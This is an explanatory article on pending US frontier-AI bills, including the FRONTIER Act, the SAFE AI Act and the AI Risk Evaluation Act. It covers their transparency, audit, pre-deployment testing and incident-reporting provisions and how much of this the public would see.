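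The FRONTIER Act has clearer rules on what becomes public. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version would require any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to issue transparency reports. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

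The public might see little of what the auditors found. PolicyRisk explains that developers could keep sensitive material confidential as long as the regulator got an unredacted copy, and that assessment reports sent to the regulator would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That is a reasonable way to protect a description of an unfixed weakness, but the exemption covers whole reports and their supporting material, so nobody could use a request like Protect Democracy's to get the harmless parts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

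Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the new proposals. Under the act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Evaluators inside a company would learn far more about its models than they do now, which could correct a threat model that underestimates them. But their presence alone would not let the company, or anyone else, correct the government.

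The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an Energy Department programme with "standardized and classified testing". The bill's text, reproduced on Congress.wiki, bars developers from deploying an advanced system without complying and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Its sponsors say it would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A separate AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees about serious incidents, so legislators would at least know when to ask for the secret explanation.

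LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators from both parties were also negotiating an AI safety bill in September. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.
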